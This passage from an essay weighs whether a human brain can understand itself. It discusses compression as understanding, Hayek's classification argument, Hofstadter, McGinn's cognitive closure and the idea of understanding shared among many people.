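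The chip also shows that a description can be complete, compact and accurate without providing understanding. Each transistor has three terminals, so a list of what every terminal connects to takes at most about 18 kilobytes. The simulator produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, some 80,000 times the size of the list. Yet the list is enough to regenerate all of that data when combined with the rule for a transistor and the few kilobytes of a game's program.

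### Understanding as compression

Chaitin has argued that understanding something means compressing it. Scheffel (2019), in *On the Solvability of the Mind–Body Problem*, explains the idea with points on a graph. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through almost any ten points, so its fit explains nothing. If a curve with three adjustable numbers passes through all ten, the points follow a real regularity. Scheffel does not count an exact computer copy of a brain's network as an explanation of the brain, because a theory has to be simpler than what it explains.

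The idea accounts for much of what people value in science. Maguire and Maguire (2011), in *Understanding the Complexity of the Mind*, give the example of Kepler, who replaced Ptolemy's complicated astronomical circles with three short laws. They contrast this with roulette results, which nobody can compress or predict.

But a compact description does not always lead to understanding. The wiring list is far shorter than a record of the chip's activity, and the rules of Go plus some learning code come close to an exact description of AlphaGo Zero, yet neither explains what the system is doing. The shortest possible description of a system would look like random digits and would not help a reader understand it. People need a description that divides the system into parts whose functions they can follow, and such a description is usually longer than the shortest one.

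Scheffel adds a different requirement, that a theory should give its answers directly. Take the rule

x_(n+1) = λ · x_n · (1 − x_n)

with λ = 3.9 and a starting value of 0.5. The next three values are about 0.975, 0.095 and 0.335. The rule fits on one line and generates the whole series, but except for a few values of λ there is no compact formula that gives, say, the hundredth value without the ninety-nine before it. Scheffel therefore doesn't accept the rule as an explanatory theory of the later values, and uses a similar argument to conclude that no theory of neurons can explain consciousness.

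This requirement seems too strict. The rule explains why 0.095 comes after 0.975, since a value close to 1 makes 1 − x very small. It also explains why the values never settle into a steady climb. Someone who knows this understands a good deal about the series, although she still has to calculate the hundredth value.

### Whether a mind's redundancy can run out

Maguire and Maguire apply the same view of science to the mind and suggest that cognitive science may face diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy regularities first and each later one takes more work and explains less. The mind may be a "deep" object, which they define as one whose reducibility no finite computation can exhaust. If so, we would never finish understanding it.

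This goes beyond Bennett's logical depth, which concerns how long a short description takes to unfold. It also can't be literally true of a brain's state at one moment, if a finite list can record that state. Each improved theory has to save at least one bit, so a list of 4 × 10^15 bits allows at most 4 × 10^15 improvements. Researchers would therefore reach the shortest description after a finite number of improvements. They might be unable to prove that it was the shortest, and would then never know that they could stop looking. The same limit applies to a long enough record of the weather.

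Maguire and Maguire base their view that minds are special on self-reference. They cite the theorems of Gödel and Turing as signs that knowledge reaches a fundamental limit when a system processes itself. They argue that a language can't fully express its own meaning, so it "seems unlikely" that understanding could be applied to itself with nothing left over. They then propose treating the mind's complexity as an axiom that science assumes rather than explains.

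A system that refers to itself can be extremely simple, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The program that counts its own characters processes its complete text and is only 44 characters long. The limits that Gödel and Turing proved apply even to systems with very short descriptions, such as Peano arithmetic.

Diminishing returns are still possible, and Maguire and Maguire present their proposal as speculation. But the evidence for it would have to come from brains. If a large share of a person's synapses record unrelated facts, theories of the brain will stop getting shorter at some point, whether or not the brain thinks about itself.

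### Hayek's argument about classification

Hayek had a more detailed argument that a brain can't fully explain itself. He thought of the brain as an apparatus for classification. To perceive something is to place it in classes that past experience has formed, and to explain something is to build a model of it from elements the brain has already classified.

Suppose a machine sorts buttons by three yes-or-no properties: whether they are red, round and large. Any one button falls under at most three headings, but the machine has to tell apart eight kinds of button. With thirty properties, it would have to tell apart more than a billion. Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of headings it falls under, and an apparatus's by the number of classes it must tell apart. On these measures, the apparatus is always far more complex than the objects it sorts. A model-builder needs to be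 more complex still, because it must represent how each element would behave in other combinations.

Hayek gave the most careful version of the thought behind Pugh's remark. He concluded that nothing can explain objects as complex as itself, so the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it could not explain itself either. Lewis (2017) describes this as a computational argument against reducing the mind to physics, rather than one based on new properties that emerge in complex wholes.

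Hayek thought that people could explain the principle of how the brain works, and he tried to do so in his book. Most people who know how a clock works know only the principle. They can say what makes the hands turn steadily, but before anyone builds a particular clock, they can't say precisely how fast it will run. Hayek ruled out an explanation of the brain detailed enough to replace statements about particular thoughts with statements about particular physical events, though he regarded the difference between explaining the principle and explaining the detail as one of degree.

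### Where Hayek's argument fails

The two measures of complexity count different things. A machine that sorts buttons by thirty properties needs about thirty detectors, one for each property. Together, their results form a different code for each of the billion kinds of button, so the machine can tell them all apart with far fewer than a billion parts. If we measure both the machine and the buttons by their number of possibilities, each has a billion, and the gap disappears.

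Another of Hayek's examples shows how compression and outside memory help. He says that a calculating machine whose highest number is 999,999,999 can't work out how many different operations it can perform, because there are too many. For instance, 500,000,000 additions of two different numbers give 999,999,999, and 499,999,999 give the number below it. But the additions follow a pattern, so nobody has to count them separately. The total for two different numbers is a billion times a billion divided by four, or 250,000,000,000,000,000, which has eighteen digits. The machine can't display them all at once, but it could show the first nine and then the other nine, and its user could write them down.

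Hayek's conclusion therefore depends on two premises that can be false. One is that a model needs a separate part for each case it covers. A model of a compressible system doesn't, because one rule can cover many cases, as one circuit design for addition covers every pair of numbers. The other is that the model has to fit inside the brain. The wiring list of a human brain, at about 500 terabytes, would fit on a few dozen large hard drives.

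Hayek accepted the second point to a surprising extent. He wrote that people who knew the principle of the brain might build a machine that reproduced its action and predicted what it would do. He compared this to building a calculator that can solve problems its designers have never solved. Such a machine would not refute him, since he was concerned with what the mind can explain directly. Its builders would have excellent predictions of their own brains but might not be able to explain them any better than before.

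Hayek also denied that people could fully explain even one mental process. He argued that each process gets its character from its relations to all the others, so an explanation of one would have to include the whole mind. His argument depends on how closely the processes are connected. If Simon was right that most complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact only weakly with one another, a model of one part can replace the rest with a brief summary and still be accurate enough for most purposes. Hayek's argument is convincing for a mind that can't be divided this way, but he offered little evidence that the human mind is like that.

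Hayek argued that a complete science would have to include a reproduction of the world, a reproduction of that reproduction, and so on without end. This is the same regress as Royce's, and it affects only descriptions that copy every detail. Hayek's case still shows that an unaided brain can't hold an exact and current model of everything it is doing, though it may be able to hold the principles by which it works.

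### Minds that may simply fall short

Hofstadter argued in the last chapters of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent people from understanding their own minds. Their brains might still be too weak to do it, through an accident of fate. A giraffe's brain is built much like a human one but obviously can't understand itself, and no theorem of logic is needed to explain why.

Hofstadter was gloomier in a later book, *I Am a Strange Loop*, where he says our nature is "such as to prevent us from fully understanding" it (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *Book Review I Am a Strange Loop*). The two positions are compatible if "fully" means in every detail. A person can't keep track of all her neurons while she uses them to think, but she might still learn how neurons produce thought.

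The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that people can never understand how their brains produce consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he argues that no species can form every concept, just as none can perceive every property of things. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. A dog is closed to the theory of electrons, for example. McGinn adopts the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they can't. He thinks consciousness has a natural, scientific explanation, but that this explanation is a mystery in Chomsky's sense. The paper ends by claiming that a deep fact about our nature is "necessarily hidden from us", as quoted in Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*.

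McGinn thinks people make sense of the world by seeing how simple elements combine according to laws, and that consciousness can't be understood as a combination of brain parts. If he is right, even a perfect description of a brain, with every part explained, would not explain consciousness.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses two senses of "understand". In one sense, people understand a thing if they have a connected and accurate theory of it. In the other, they understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them. Either can occur without the other:

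| | The theory makes intuitive sense | It never will |
|---|---|---|
| People can reach a true theory | The principle of a clock | Perhaps quantum mechanics |
| People can't reach a true theory | A false theory that seems right | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a combination of two places. Physicists may never find this intuitive, but they can use the equations to predict very accurately what particles do. McGinn describes how the head spins when people try to imagine matter producing experience, and Vlerick and Boudry argue that this is evidence only about what feels intelligible. The difficulty doesn't show that no scientist could find the correct theory. Ptolemy's astronomy made sense to people for centuries even though it was wrong.

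Their reply refutes McGinn's argument but not his conclusion, as they acknowledge. There may be truths about consciousness that people can't reach, although nobody has shown that there are. The reply also leaves self-understanding in doubt, because a correct theory of the brain might resemble quantum mechanics, in that people could check and use it without ever feeling that it described them. A simplified self-model, by contrast, can feel entirely convincing and still be wrong about what a person is.

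### Understanding shared among many people

Nobody studies the brain alone and from memory, but arguments that a brain is too small to understand itself usually concern a brain working that way. Besides having a different brain from Hofstadter's giraffe, a neuroscientist can write things down, use a microscope, and read what thousands of other people have found.

People can divide the work of understanding a system even if none of them understands the whole. Suppose one person knows how a chip's adder works and another knows how the chip decodes instructions. If each also knows what the other's part does, though not how, together they can explain why a program gives the result it does. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's theory of the brain to groups of scientists. It argues that scientific knowledge lies partly in how individual contributions fit together, much as Hayek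 thought that the meaning of a nerve impulse depends on its connections to others.

A community understands a brain if its members can combine their knowledge to answer questions about why a particular thing happens in it. A library without readers can't do this because it only stores descriptions. The community needs people who know roughly what each group of specialists can explain, and specialists who can state their results briefly enough for others to use.

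How far this can go depends on how the brain is organized. At ten bits a second, the rate that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, one person would need more than 12 million years to go through a brain's wiring list. Eight billion people sharing the list equally would need about 14 hours, but each would then know the positions and strengths of only some twelve thousand connections, and nobody would know what any of them were for. The community would do much better if the brain divides into parts whose functions can be described, because each person could learn one part and rely on other people's summaries of the rest. If every part depends on the details of all the others, as Hayek believed of the mind, the summaries would leave out too much.

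The student who wants to understand her own brain would then have to rely on people who had studied it. She could ask them why she remembers one face and forgets another, and follow their answer one part at a time, as far as she liked. By the last part she would probably have forgotten most of the earlier ones, but she could look them up again.
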